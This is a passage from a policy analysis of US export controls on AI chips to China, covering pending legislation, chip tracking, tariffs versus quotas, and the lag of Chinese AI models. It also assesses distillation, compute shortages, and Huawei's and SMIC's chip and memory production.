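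China would lose few legal chips on the day the act took effect. BIS already presumes it will refuse licences for Blackwell chips, and the H200 is from an older generation. The act would mainly limit the president's power to change the controls. The Commerce Department can currently loosen them without asking Congress, as it did in January 2026. *Nvidia faces new congressional push to curb China's access to AI chips*, a Reuters explainer in The Standard, describes how the bill would give Congress a larger role in reviewing such changes. A firmer ban could still affect investment, because a chipmaker planning a new factory would stop counting on Chinese orders.

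The Match Act concerns chipmaking capacity. American officials would first negotiate with allies over the chipmaking equipment that allied companies sell to China, and the administration would then have to impose controls beyond American borders. ASML expects about 20 per cent of its 2026 revenue to come from China. An earlier draft would have forbidden companies like ASML to service restricted machines already in Chinese factories, but the version that went into the package allows this with American permission. The change matters because most controls only slow the growth of Chinese production, while a ban on servicing may reduce current production by leaving machines unrepaired.

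The Chip Security Act would have the Commerce Department require a way to track advanced chips after export, by location or through an inventory. It would make existing export bans harder to evade without creating new ones.

The GAIN AI Act, sponsored by Senator Jim Banks, would have made chipmakers offer advanced chips to American buyers before sending them to China. Congress dropped it from the defence bill in 2025 after Nvidia lobbied against it with White House support. Its effect would have depended on chip scarcity more than that of any of the other measures. It would have worked almost like a ban in early 2026, when American companies wanted every new chip they could get, but it would have changed nothing if factories had had enough capacity to serve everyone. At a Senate hearing on 3 December 2026, Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, said that the best chips should go to American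 companies, and Banks asked why Nvidia had spent $5 million fighting his bill.

The Remote Access Security Act, which has passed the House twice, is not one of the three. It would mainly extend the November rule to data centres inside the United States. Chinese companies can legally rent chips there too, and the rule does not cover this because a chip installed in Texas has not been exported. Tan suspects that Chinese companies mostly avoid American data centres, where Washington can watch them more easily. Some may reconsider now that renting in Malaysia requires a licence.

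None of these bills was law on 4 December. Congress had not yet voted on the defence package, and its final text was not public. Passage looked likely, since Congress has passed a defence bill every year for half a century. Marketplace's *The Nvidia scandal has Congress eyeing legislation to rein in chip sales* (2026) quotes the head of The Alliance for Secure AI, an advocacy group, who put the chance of at least a couple of the measures passing at up to 65 per cent. He gave that figure before news broke that the last of the necessary lawmakers had agreed. President Trump had not endorsed the bills, but he wanted the military spending in the same package.

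### Tracking chips and measuring what they do

One way to check a chip's location is to time its reply to a server. A server in Singapore, for example, sends the chip a random number, which the chip signs with a secret key and sends back. No signal travels faster than light, which covers about 300 kilometres per millisecond, so if the reply arrives within ten milliseconds, the chip is at most 1,500 kilometres away. It can't be in Shenzhen, which is about 2,600 kilometres from Singapore. A slow reply is much weaker evidence of location, since the network may be busy. The method also fails if someone extracts the key, and it can't locate a chip that its owner has disconnected, though an inspector would know which chip to ask about.

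An industry group that includes Nvidia had argued that tracking was untested and might not be technically possible. On 30 November 2026, three days before Huang's hearing, Nvidia announced that it would require some cloud companies outside the United States to install its own tracking software, which American officials could use for audits. The announcement weakens the claim that tracking might be impossible, but it doesn't show that the software would work against an owner who fed it false data.

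Location tracking does not show who is using a chip, so one in Malaysia that ByteDance rents passes every location test. If the government tracked chips but did not limit renting, some buyers would switch from smuggling to renting, and limiting renting without tracking would move some from renting to smuggling. The Chip Security Act and the November rule are therefore each more effective when the other is in force.

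Checking how people use chips is harder. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (Ansari, 2026) reviews 20 technical methods and finds that export controls assume officials can confirm a chip's end user, detect diversion and prevent remote use, but provide no means of doing so. Cloud companies' billing records already show the type and number of chips a customer uses and for how long. Software that examines power use and network traffic has identified AI training with 95 per cent accuracy, but nobody has systematically tested it against customers who disguise their work. Enforcing the exemption for recommender systems would be harder still, because the software would have to tell one kind of AI from another.

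Ideally, a meter on the chip would enforce limits on training runs by counting operations and stopping at a set number. The H100 already has counters that could do part of this, but they were designed for finding faults. Ansari considers them the weakest option against a determined opponent because they can be reached through the chip's firmware. Purpose-built meters would take 18 months to four years to develop and about four more years to become common. Until then, a government that set such a limit would depend largely on what developers chose to report.

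### A charge or a cap

The United States restricts H200 sales with a 25 per cent charge and a quantity cap set out in the Federal Register.

A charge reduces sales only by deterring buyers who were barely willing to buy without it. Nvidia reportedly asked $27,000 for an H200, which makes the charge $6,750 a chip, or $54,000 for a server with eight. Such a server cost about $900,000 in mainland China in October 2026, and a company willing to pay that much won't be deterred by a $54,000 charge.

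In the invented example from the section on price, chips cost $30,000 in the United States, and Chinese companies would buy 60,000 at that price and 2,000 fewer for every $1,000 increase. A 25 per cent charge adds $7,500 to the price and cuts sales to 45,000. If buyers bought only 200 fewer for every $1,000 increase, the same charge would cut sales to 58,500.

Suppose officials want to hold sales to 20,000 chips. With the original demand, they could impose a charge of $20,000 a chip, or 67 per cent, or they could license 20,000 chips and let the Chinese price rise to $50,000. The result is the same if they know exactly how much buyers want. If demand then grows by 40,000 chips at every price, sales rise to 60,000 under the charge, but under the cap they stay at 20,000 and the price rises to $70,000. Chinese demand for AI chips has been growing fast and is hard to predict, so a government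 that aims to limit China's compute should prefer a cap.

A cap has the drawback of making licences valuable. If 20,000 chips are licensed and each is worth $20,000 more in China than in the United States, somebody gains $400 million. Nvidia gets the money if it charges $50,000 per chip, and the Chinese buyers named on the licences get it if Nvidia keeps its price at $30,000. Adding the $7,500 charge would give the US government $150 million of this gain without changing the number of chips sold. The charge is much better at taxing the licence holders' gain than at limiting sales.

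Gains of this size give companies a strong reason to lobby the officials who decide each application. The government could auction the licences and collect the whole gain, but an auction might violate the constitutional ban on export taxes. That ban is probably why the government charged a tariff on imports instead of taxing exports.

In 2026, Beijing's import approvals restricted H200 sales more tightly than the American cap did, so much of the gain from the scarcity probably went to the Chinese companies that held approvals. If they paid close to Nvidia's reported price, they got the chips for less than half of what a dealer in mainland China was asking.

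## Whether less compute has meant weaker Chinese models

According to 80,000 Hours' *China's AI runs on American chips*, Chinese developers have about a sixteenth of their American rivals' computing power, yet their best models score about as well as American ones did six and a half months earlier. Critics of export controls take this short lag as proof that the controls have failed. Supporters reply that Chinese developers keep up by copying American models and using American chips. The second test of the policy is whether Chinese models are worse, or arrive later, than they would have without the controls, which the lag alone doesn't show.

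### How far behind Chinese models are

Epoch AI measures how far Chinese models lag behind American ones with its Capabilities Index, which combines a model's results on many tests into one score. For each day, it takes the best Chinese model's score and calculates how long ago the leading American model last scored no higher, treating scores within one point as equal. From 2023 to the end of 2025, the lag averaged seven months. It peaked at 14 months in May 2024, just before a Chinese model first passed OpenAI's GPT-4, and has been as short as four months.

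How far Chinese models lag behind American ones depends on the starting date used. Zhipu's GLM-5.1, released in April 2026, scores 149.9, almost the same as OpenAI's GPT-5, which came out eight months earlier. But the best American models stayed near 150 until Google released Gemini 3 Pro in November 2025, so Epoch AI's method puts GLM-5.1 less than five months behind.

In May 2026 Epoch AI estimated that open-weight models, whose parameters anyone can download, had trailed closed ones by an average of four months since January. Nearly all the leading Chinese models are open-weight and the leading American ones are closed, so this is roughly a comparison of the two countries. The gap in scores averaged eight points. Epoch AI finds that the frontier has been rising by 14 points a year, and at that rate an eight-point gap amounts to about seven months. The four-month estimate is therefore weak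 evidence that the lag has shortened.

The table also includes estimates from the UK AI Security Institute, Bloomberg Intelligence (reported in ChinaTechNews' *China narrows the AI gap with the US to a record-low 6%*, 2026), the Chinese state newspaper China Daily (*China narrowing AI gap with US*, 2026), and Tom's Hardware (*Beijing's AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind*).

| Source | What it compares | How far China trails | Date |
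|---|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI | Best Chinese and American models | 7 months on average | 2023 to 2025 |
| Epoch AI | Open-weight and closed models | 4 months, or 8 points | May 2026 |
| Bloomberg Intelligence | Performance of leading models | 6 per cent | June 2026 |
| UK AI Security Institute | Cyber tasks | 4 to 7 months | July 2026 |
| China Daily | Performance of leading models | About 3 per cent | October 2026 |
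| Epoch AI, in Tom's Hardware | GLM-5.3 and Claude Opus 5.5 | 6 to 7 months | Autumn 2026 |
| Artificial Analysis, in Tom's Hardware | Kimi K3.1 Pro (47 points) and Claude Fable 5.2 (65) | 28 per cent | November 2026 |

The percentages depend heavily on the choice of tests. The shortfalls of 3 per cent in October and 28 per cent in November come from different measures, and Artificial Analysis, a firm that ranks models, had just added tests on which Chinese models do worse, so the increase doesn't mean that Chinese models got much worse in between. Easy tests hide differences between models. El Financiero's *La IA china acorta distancias* (2026) reports that when Bloomberg Businessweek asked seven American and Chinese models to build a website for an imaginary coffee shop, most got every function right.

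Kimi K3, which the Beijing start-up Moonshot released in July 2026, was the strongest evidence that China had caught up. Of the 35 tests Moonshot published, K3 beat OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol on 19 and Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 on 12 (scaling01, 2026, *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?*). Developers choose which tests to publish, but K3 also came third in Artificial Analysis's ranking, behind only those two models.

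Release dates probably understate the American lead. American companies often use their most capable models internally for months before selling them, while Chinese companies tend to release theirs quickly. ChinaTalk's *If US AI slows down, what happens to Chinese AI?* adds two months to the estimated lag for this, a figure that is its author's personal estimate. In late November, Tom's Hardware warned that the lag could reach nine months, but gave no calculation. A lag of five to nine months fits most of the evidence for late 2026.

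### DeepSeek and the $5.6 million model

The idea that Chinese companies can do without much compute comes largely from DeepSeek. In December 2024 the company released a model called V3, followed a month later by R1, a version of V3 trained to reason at length before answering. DeepSeek reported that training V3 took about 2.8 million chip-hours on H800s, which Nvidia could legally sell to China until October 2023. At a rental price of $2 per chip-hour, that comes to $5.6 million. American companies were spending tens of millions of dollars on their models. After R1's release, Nvidia lost almost $600 billion in market value in a day.

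The number of hours is believable. Epoch AI estimates that V3 took 3.4 × 10²⁴ operations, and an H800 working at 40 per cent of its peak 16-bit speed would need about 2.4 million hours for that. But the $5.6 million covers only chip rental for one successful run. It leaves out salaries, the extra training for R1 and, by DeepSeek's own account, earlier research and experiments. DeepSeek used about 2,000 chips for the run, a small part of its reported stock.

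Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* finds that the Chinese developers Zhipu and MiniMax use more compute for experiments than for their final training runs. A company short of chips can try fewer ideas, but the cost of its final training run omits experiments and doesn't show which ideas it never tried.

DeepSeek's later models are still evidence against a simple link between compute and quality. By Epoch AI's estimates, V3.2, released in December 2025, took 4.2 × 10²⁴ operations and scored 146.5 on the Capabilities Index. Grok 4, released five months earlier by Elon Musk's company xAI, took about 120 times as much compute and scored 147.4. Part of the explanation is that Grok 4's score was low for the compute it used. GPT-5 scored higher with about an eighth as much, though Epoch AI labels that estimate speculative.

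Chinese models then grew much larger. DeepSeek's V4 has more than twice as many parameters as V3, and Kimi K3 has 2.8 trillion, nearly twice as many as V4. DeepSeek plans to train its next model, V5, mainly on Huawei's chips in 2027, which will be a better test than V3 of what China can do without Nvidia.

### Doing more with less

Chinese companies have worked hard at saving compute. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution described their methods to a House committee in April 2026. One is to build a model as a "mixture of experts", which uses only some of its parameters for each token. DeepSeek's V3 uses 37 billion of its 671 billion parameters at a time, so it does about an eighteenth of the arithmetic it would do if it used them all. With sparse attention, which DeepSeek developed and Zhipu adopted, a model processes only some of the earlier text for each new token. Quantisation stores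 each parameter in fewer bits, and going from eight bits to four halves the memory the parameters need.

American companies use similar methods, but Chan (2026) argues that Chinese ones put more effort into them "largely out of necessity". *U.S. Technological Containment and the Rise of China's Open AI Ecosystem* (Jin, Kunievsky and colleagues, 2026) found that after the 2022 controls Chinese researchers shifted towards topics such as compression and more efficient ways of adapting models. The timing fits Chan's explanation, but this is only a correlation. Chinese companies also have less money than American ones, so they would have had reason to economise anyway.

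As Amodei argues, better methods don't necessarily narrow the gap. Researchers often combine hardware and software in one quantity, which Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* defines as

effective compute = compute-efficiency gain × training compute

Suppose an American developer has 16 units of compute and a Chinese one has 1. The Chinese developer finds a method that halves the compute needed for any given result, so its effective compute rises to 2. If it keeps the method secret, the American advantage falls from 16-fold to eightfold. If it publishes the method, as Chinese developers usually do, the American developer can use it too, which raises its effective compute to 32 and restores the 16-fold advantage. To catch up through efficiency alone, the Chinese developer would have to find methods 16 times as efficient as its rival's and keep them secret.

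Scarcity probably doesn't make a laboratory better at finding such methods, either. Anson Ho of Epoch AI, whom ChinaTalk cites, sees little reason to expect developers with few chips to innovate faster than those with many, who can run more experiments. Ideas do spread to developers who are behind, sometimes quickly. A small academic team came close to reproducing AlphaFold 2, Google DeepMind's system for predicting the shapes of proteins, within seven months of its release, although little about the system was public. Epoch AI still doubts that copying and leaked ideas could make up for a tenfold difference in compute.

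This reasoning applies to the US lead, not to a fixed level of capability, such as being able to find a serious flaw in a bank's software. If better methods halve the compute needed each year, a developer with one unit of compute will be able to do in four years a task that takes 16 units today. Efficiency gains therefore make the controls less effective at keeping a particular dangerous capability from China, even if the United States stays just as far ahead.

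### Copying from American models

A developer can also save compute through distillation, which means training its model on a better model's answers. In Senate testimony, Toner (2026) cites a report in which Anthropic accused DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax of using more than 24,000 accounts to collect answers from Claude in 16 million exchanges. By September, Anthropic was counting nearly 200 million exchanges and had also accused Alibaba and Zhipu. These are Anthropic's own counts, and it competes with the companies it accuses and wants stricter rules. Moonshot denies that distillation explains K3's performance and credits changes in the model's design.

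Distillation is so useful because much of what is new in the leading models now comes from trial and error, which takes a lot of computing power. In reinforcement learning, a developer sets a model a problem, lets it try many solutions and rewards those that work. American companies use more than half of their computing resources for such methods, up from a twentieth in early 2024, according to the Hindustan Times' *China increasingly depends on copying American AI*. A follower can train on the successful solutions and skip much of the search. When DeepSeek trained a small model on 800,000 examples from its own most powerful model, the small model's score on a mathematics test rose from 14.6 to 45.8 per cent.

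Researchers disagree about how much of China's progress distillation explains. Beren (2026), in *Distillation Aint What It Used To Be*, accepts that it gives a model's reasoning a good start but denies that it is the main driver. Interconnects' *How much does distillation really matter for Chinese LLMs?* finds the likely effect of the distillation campaigns Anthropic described "very mixed", and notes that most distillation is routine work such as cleaning up existing data. Chan also thinks distillation can't fully explain China's progress, because Chinese researchers publish real innovations of their own.

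ChinaTalk reports that the Institute for Progress used the way capability has risen with compute in the past to calculate that a 16-fold compute advantage should give American developers a lead of about 13 months. The institute estimates that distillation lets Chinese developers make up about 6.5 of those months. Saif Khan of the Centre for Technology & Statecraft in Washington similarly thinks the lag could almost double without distillation.

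The institute's estimate leaves a lag of 6.5 months, almost exactly what people observe. It may overstate the effect of distillation, because it arrives at that lag without counting the other advantages followers have. ChinaTalk lists several, including published research, stolen secrets, and training data and practice tasks that become much cheaper a few months after the leaders buy them.

In autumn 2026 American companies began to make distillation harder. Anthropic and OpenAI now hide their models' full reasoning and try to block suspicious accounts. Anthropic reports that in early results distillers collect 90 to 99 per cent less data, but it expects them to find ways around the safeguards. A customer who uses Claude to write software still sees the code and each step the model takes, and a Chinese developer can test that code and train on whatever works. Chinese models also come closest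 to American ones in coding, and Zhipu's GLM-5.2 topped one worldwide coding ranking in June.

The first reported effects came in late November. Zhipu missed its planned release that month of its next flagship, GLM-5.5, partly because of the safeguards, according to a person quoted in *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development*, a Reuters report in The Business Times. Moonshot had reportedly begun to distil from Google's and Meta's models instead. If Chinese models fall further behind in 2027, it will be hard to say why, because the safeguards and the rule on rented chips came within a few months of each other.

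### The missing comparison

Nobody can observe how good Chinese models would be if Chinese companies could buy whatever chips they wanted. Comparing the models' lag before and after the controls isn't possible either, since Epoch AI's index starts in 2023 and the first rules date from October 2022. The lag shortened over the next three years while the rules became stricter, but in that period Chinese companies also gained more compute through H20s, smuggled chips and rented clusters, and learned to copy reasoning models.

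Companies that face no controls fall behind too. In spring 2025 Meta, which had far more chips than DeepSeek, released Llama 4 Maverick. It scored 132.7 on Epoch AI's index, while the version of DeepSeek's V3 released two weeks earlier scored 136.5. Mistral, the leading French developer, scored 134.9 in May. Chips are not enough to put a developer at the frontier, and some of China's lag would probably exist without the controls.

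Lower spending is another likely cause. Alibaba plans to invest $53 billion in AI over three years, while Microsoft spent about $80 billion in 2025 alone. Chan still believes the controls have slowed China's AI development in the near term.

The Institute for Progress's figures allow a rough estimate of how much of the lag the controls caused. If 16 times the compute, or four doublings, is worth 13 months, each doubling is worth a little over three months. Had Chinese companies kept the share of the world's compute that their 2021 purchases from Nvidia suggest, they would have had nearly twice as much at the end of 2025. In that case, the controls set them back about three months. If their share would have halved anyway, the controls did not set them back at all. The estimate leaves out any gains from using chips more productively in larger clusters, but it suggests that the controls account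 for less than half of the lag.

The origin of the chips behind China's best models makes the comparison harder still. tilmanr and Schaeffer (2026), in *"How many months are Chinese models behind" is the wrong question*, separate the capability China produces with its own chips, data and researchers from the capability it gets from the United States through distillation, smuggled hardware and other means. A strong Chinese model built on American chips may show that chips are getting past the controls or, in the case of V3, which was trained on H800s, that the first rule allowed too much. It doesn't show that China can manage without American chips.

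Singh reports in *US moves to restrict China's remote access to AI chips* that DePue's claim about Blackwell chips covers the latest models from DeepSeek, Moonshot, MiniMax and Ant Group. The claim is unverified and rests on DePue's own research, which he described in a post on X. Other reporting lends it some support in Moonshot's case. A person who knows Moonshot's operations told Reuters that the company rents compute for training and prefers providers abroad, and The Information reported that it had dropped a $150 million deal for Blackwell chips in Indonesia.

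Zhipu's GLM-5, released in February 2026, is the usual counterexample. According to a Brookings article from that month, it matches American coding models while "relying entirely on domestic Chinese chips". The article doesn't distinguish between training the model on Chinese chips and running it on them, which is much easier. Training it entirely on Chinese chips would be good evidence that China no longer needs Nvidia. GLM-5 scored 146.6 on Epoch AI's index, about nine points below Claude Opus 4.6, which Anthropic had released six days earlier. Reuters later reported that a source expected the new limits on rented chips to delay GLM-5.5 into 2027, which suggests that Zhipu still depends on American hardware.

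That report contains the most direct evidence that compute affects when Chinese models appear. Moonshot has released a major model every six months, in July 2025, January 2026 and July 2026. The company expects the interval to grow to a year or more if it loses its overseas chips entirely, and the person who described its plans said capacity inside China could not make up the loss. Its next flagship, Kimi K4, might then come out in mid-2027. These are forecasts from unnamed people, and Moonshot is looking for chips in Europe. It is also more exposed than most of its rivals, so its delay would be a poor guide to the whole industry.

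Chinese developers have made the same point in public. In July 2024 DeepSeek's founder, Liang Wenfeng, told an interviewer that the ban on advanced chips was a problem for the company and that money never had been. He said this before DeepSeek released V3, which many people took as proof that the ban didn't matter.

### Training a model and serving it

A company that has trained an excellent model still needs chips to run it for customers. The industry analyst Bajarin (2026) reports in *China's AI Arms Race Runs Through Its Chips* that demand after K3's release brought Moonshot close to the limit of its servers, and the company stopped taking new subscriptions while it added capacity. Zhipu had already limited sign-ups for its coding product for the same reason.

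AI companies have to divide their chips between training models and serving them to customers. In January 2026 Justin Lin, who then led development of Alibaba's Qwen models, said that OpenAI could devote enormous amounts of compute to research on its next models, while his own team used most of its compute to serve existing customers. A popular model can therefore slow work on its successor, especially at a company that can't buy more chips.

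Chinese models are nevertheless cheap. In Bloomberg Businessweek's test, building the coffee shop's website cost $11.91 with Kimi K3 and $48.99 with Claude Fable 5. K3's price is low partly because its design needs less computation, but also because Moonshot chose to turn customers away instead of raising the price until demand fell to what its servers could handle, much as TSMC does with its own customers. K3's price is therefore a poor measure of how short of chips Moonshot is.

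Open weights relieve part of the shortage. Foreign companies can download a Chinese model and run it on their own or rented chips, which the controls don't restrict. Airbnb, DoorDash and the cryptocurrency exchange Coinbase all use Chinese models on local servers. Polsia, a San Francisco start-up, cut its AI bill from $1 million a month to $100,000 by moving most of its work to a MiniMax model, though its founder said he would use Anthropic's if cost didn't matter. China's chip shortage does little to stop this kind of use, but when a foreign company runs a free model on its own servers, the Chinese developer may earn nothing. China's six leading AI firms together earn about a tenth as much from AI as OpenAI and Anthropic do, which leaves them less money for chips of any kind.

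## Whether controls speed up China's own chip production

When Washington stops Nvidia from selling a chip in China, some of the money Chinese customers would have spent on it goes to Huawei. Critics argue that the controls give Chinese chipmakers customers, revenue and state support they would otherwise lack, so they make more and better chips than they would in an open market. CSIS's *China's Localization Drive in Semiconductors Gains Impetus from Allied Chip Export Controls* describes the controls as "inadvertently catalyzing" a more unified and urgent push for self-sufficiency. The Cipher Brief goes further, claiming that China now has a parallel system of innovation free of Western influence, but this is hard to reconcile with the evidence that Chinese developers still train on Nvidia's chips.

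Supporters reply that China wanted its own chip industry long before the controls. Asia Society's essay defending the controls dates the drive to 2014 and says China has since spent hundreds of billions of dollars on it, some of which was lost to waste and fraud. According to CSIS's *The True Impact of Allied Export Controls*, a state fund invested in the toolmaker AMEC in 2015, and AMEC's competitor Naura received $1.3 billion in state support in 2021, the year before the first chip rules. Supporters add that the controls on chipmaking equipment slow the factories that would have to meet the extra demand.

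The controls didn't create Beijing's ambition to make its own chips, but they may have helped to fulfil it. Even years of subsidies for a Chinese toolmaker may not persuade Chinese factories to buy its machines while better foreign ones are on sale, but a ban removes that alternative. After the December 2024 controls, which applied to 140 companies, Naura and the design-software firm Empyrean promised to speed up their work, according to Digital Watch's *China boosts localisation after US chip curbs*.

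Much of this argument is about two kinds of control. A ban on Nvidia's chips raises demand for Huawei's, while controls on chipmaking equipment and memory limit how many Huawei can supply. If Huawei can already sell every chip it makes, extra demand raises prices and lengthens the wait for chips, but production increases only once someone has built more capacity.

### Who sells AI chips in China

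The market-research firm IDC estimates that Nvidia shipped 2.2 million AI chips in China in 2025 and had 55 per cent of the market, compared with the 95 per cent Nvidia claimed before the controls (Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia market share in China falls to less than 60 percent*). *Nvidias China AI-chip share falls as Huawei closes gap, report finds* (Baptista and Pan, 2026) gives IDC's figures for the first half of 2026. Nvidia's share had fallen to 34 per cent and its shipments to 678,000, down 44 per cent from a year earlier. Huawei shipped 572,000 chips, up from just over 300,000. Alibaba's T-Head, Cambricon, Baidu's Kunlunxin and Hygon together had another 19 per cent of the market.

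By these percentages, Nvidia sold about 530,000 fewer chips than a year before, yet the whole market grew by about 5 per cent. Chinese buyers therefore replaced the missing Nvidia chips, at least in number, mostly with Chinese ones. That supports the first part of the critics' claim. Jensen Huang blames Washington for handing a $50 billion market to Huawei, but Beijing is also responsible, because it discouraged companies from buying even the Nvidia chips that Washington allowed.

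A larger share of sales doesn't show that China's factories are making more chips, because Huawei may have been selling chips built from foreign parts it had bought years earlier.

### Printing fine circuits without EUV

SMIC, China's largest contract chipmaker, can't buy EUV machines, because the Dutch government has never let ASML ship one to China. It relies on an older method, immersion lithography, which uses light with a wavelength of 193 nanometres instead of 13.5. In a single exposure these machines can print parallel lines about 80 nanometres apart. On a 7-nanometre-class chip the finest lines are about 40 nanometres apart, and on a 5-nanometre-class chip about 30. (The names are trade labels and no longer describe anything on the chip.)

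SMIC gets around this by patterning a layer in several rounds, printing and etching one set of lines and then adding more in the gaps. A 7-nanometre-class layer takes at least two rounds, and a 5-nanometre-class layer takes three or four. Each round has to line up with the previous one to within a few nanometres, and every extra round raises the chance of ruining the die.

The losses add up quickly. If a chip has 20 fine layers and each round leaves 99 per cent of the dies intact, then 82 per cent of the dies survive with one round per layer (0.99²⁰), but only 55 per cent with three (0.99⁶⁰). The extra rounds also take more machine time, so a factory with a fixed number of machines finishes fewer wafers.

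Asia Society's essay puts the cost of SMIC's 5-nanometre-class process at 40 to 50 per cent above TSMC's, and its yield, the share of dies that work, at about a third of TSMC's. If the higher cost is per wafer, each working chip costs more than four times as much as TSMC's. A government that wants the chips badly enough can pay the extra cost, but the low yield is harder to make up for. SMIC needs about three times as many wafers for the same output, and the controls limit how many machines it can get to process them.

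The lack of EUV matters less for Huawei's current AI chips. The Ascend 910C uses a 7-nanometre-class process, and TSMC made its first 7-nanometre chips without EUV in 2018, and later made Nvidia's A100 the same way. Press reports in early 2025 put the yield of Huawei's AI chips at about 40 per cent, double that of a year before. The rest of the yield shortfall probably comes from SMIC's shorter experience and its trouble getting other foreign tools, parts and servicing. SMIC can improve on all of these, but the lack of EUV will matter more with each new generation of chips.

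Foreign Policy In Focus' *The Chip War with China Is Failing*, a commentary against the controls, notes that SMIC has pushed foreign tools past their rated specifications to make chips the rules were meant to stop it from making. It also concedes that the controls delayed China's most advanced processes by several years. Electronics360's *Export controls slowed China's chip ambitions. They didn't stop them* (2026) predicts that lithography will remain a bottleneck, but says the restrictions have led China to build its own industry from the ground up.

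### Memory, and the foreign parts in Huawei's chips

By 2026, high-bandwidth memory (HBM) was probably a tighter limit on China's chip production than lithography. Manufacturers make HBM by running thousands of tiny vertical connections through each memory die and bonding eight or more dies into a stack. One bad layer can spoil the whole stack. CXMT, China's largest maker of ordinary working memory, had little experience with this process. The December 2024 rule stopped Chinese chip designers from legally buying any HBM then in production unless it came packaged with a chip.

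Huawei had stocked up on high-bandwidth memory beforehand. SemiAnalysis estimated in September 2025 that Huawei had obtained about 13 million stacks, largely from Samsung. A 910C needs eight stacks, and the older 910B needs four. The chips ChinaTalk counted through the end of 2025 would have used about 7.6 million stacks. The 572,000 chips Huawei shipped in the first half of 2026 would have used another 2.3 to 4.6 million, depending on the mix of the two models, leaving 0.8 to 3.1 million.

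Much the same is true of the processor dies. The chips in ChinaTalk's count would have used up 1.9 million of the nearly three million dies that Huawei obtained from TSMC through another company. The chips Huawei shipped in the first half of 2026, with one or two dies each, would have required another 0.6 to 1.1 million.

In principle, every Ascend chip in these counts could contain dies made in Taiwan and memory made in Korea. But SMIC made some of the dies, so Huawei may have had more TSMC dies left over, though it will also have lost some in packaging. Huawei has also announced its own memory for its newer chips, which would make its stock of Korean memory last longer. Better evidence of what Chinese factories can do should come in 2027, when the stocks of TSMC dies and Korean memory are both likely to be low or gone.

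CXMT planned to start mass-producing HBM in 2026. SemiAnalysis expected it to make about two million stacks that year, though nobody outside the company knows how many will work. Two million would be enough for 250,000 Huawei 910Cs, or about 185,000 H100-equivalents. That is close to Grunewald's forecast of 200,000 for Huawei chips made in China, though he may have relied on similar sources.

The memory shortage gives supporters of denial an argument against selling China finished chips too. Asia Society's essay points out that a complete Nvidia chip contains parts that China can't yet make in quantity. It also argues that if Chinese developers can buy Nvidia's chips, Huawei will have more of its own to export. Few H200s arrived in China in 2026, so this prediction has hardly been tested.

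### How many chips, and how much they can do

In June 2025 Jeffrey Kessler of the Commerce Department told Congress that Huawei could make at most 200,000 AI chips that year. According to IDC, it shipped four times as many. In September 2025 Bloomberg reported that Huawei aimed to make about 600,000 910Cs in 2026. White House officials expected "a few million", according to the House Select Committee on China. DIGITIMES's *China high-end AI accelerator market 2026* forecasts the output of all Chinese vendors and puts Huawei's share of the domestic market at more than half.

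| Period | What the figure counts | Chips | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2025 | Most that Huawei could make | 200,000 | Kessler |
| 2025 | Huawei's shipments | About 812,000 | IDC, in Tom's Hardware |
| 2025 | All Chinese vendors' shipments | 1.65 million | IDC, in Tom's Hardware |
| First half of 2026 | Huawei's shipments | 572,000 | IDC, in Baptista and Pan |
| 2026 | Huawei's target for the 910C | 600,000 | Bloomberg |
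| 2026 | 910Cs that US officials expected | "A few million" | House Select Committee |
| 2026 | All Chinese vendors' high-end chips | 2.12 million | DIGITIMES |

Kessler's figure was for production and IDC's was for shipments, so the stock of foreign parts may explain much of the difference. The estimates also differ in which chips they count. DIGITIMES expects Chinese shipments to grow by 136 per cent in 2026, which implies shipments of about 900,000 chips in 2025. That is little more than half of IDC's figure for that year, presumably because DIGITIMES leaves out the weaker chips.

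Even an accurate chip count would be a poor measure of computing power, because the chips differ so much. ChinaTalk's figures imply that a 910B equals about 0.37 H100s and a 910C twice that. Huawei's 572,000 chips could therefore amount to between 210,000 and 420,000 H100-equivalents. Newer models aren't always faster. Tom's Hardware reports that Huawei claims its Atlas 350, released in spring 2026, has nearly three times the performance of Nvidia's H20. If Huawei means arithmetic speed, the Atlas 350 equals about 0.45 H100s, well below the 910C.

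The uncertainty is far greater for Nvidia, since IDC doesn't break down its shipments by model. If all 678,000 of its chips were H20s, they would equal about 100,000 H100s in computing power, less than Huawei's total. If they were all smuggled B300s, they would equal 1.7 million. Huawei is closing the gap with Nvidia in number of chips, but it could still be far behind in computing power.

The Institute for Progress put the output of Chinese factories in 2026 at 1 to 2 per cent of the American total. If it was counting in B300s, its scenarios imply American output of about 17 million H100-equivalents. CXMT's planned memory would then be enough for about 1 per cent of that, and Huawei's target of 600,000 910Cs would equal 2.6 per cent. If Huawei shipped as many chips in the second half of the year as in the first, its total would be 2.5 to 5 per cent, including chips made with foreign parts.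 The institute's range looks a little low for what Huawei sold and about right for what China could make without its stockpiles.

These figures do not show what China would have made without controls. Economists have tried to answer that kind of question for earlier restrictions.

### What happens to firms under export controls

Most of the research looks at the Entity List, the Bureau of Industry and Security's list of foreign organisations that nobody may supply with American technology without a licence. Studies usually use a method called difference-in-differences, which compares how a firm changes after a restriction with how similar unrestricted firms change over the same period.

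Crosignani, Han and colleagues (2024), in *Securing Technological Leadership?*, a staff report of the Federal Reserve Bank of New York, matched 732 Chinese entities on the Bureau's lists with records of who supplies whom. After being listed, Chinese firms replaced American suppliers with Chinese ones, and their total number of suppliers barely changed. Sellers outside the United States also benefited, with total revenue rising most for those in countries allied with Washington. ASML, for example, kept selling advanced machines to Chinese firms for years after American toolmakers had to stop.

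The American sellers found it harder to adapt. Over the next three years they gained no extra customers at home or in friendly countries to replace the Chinese ones. Their revenue fell by 8.6 per cent and their staff by 6.6 per cent, relative to similar exporters. The 156 suppliers with share-price data immediately lost $130 billion in market value. Nvidia was luckier in 2026, because other buyers were waiting for its chips.

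Crosignani and colleagues didn't measure whether the new suppliers were as good as the old ones. *Export Controls and Innovation in Sanctioned Countries* (Liu, Liu and colleagues, 2025) comes closer by studying research and patents after a 2007 American rule on goods with military uses. Officials had drawn up a list of 77 product categories and then dropped 18, partly because the United States exported a lot of them or other countries sold them too. The study compares Chinese firms that had imported the restricted products with firms that had imported only the dropped ones.

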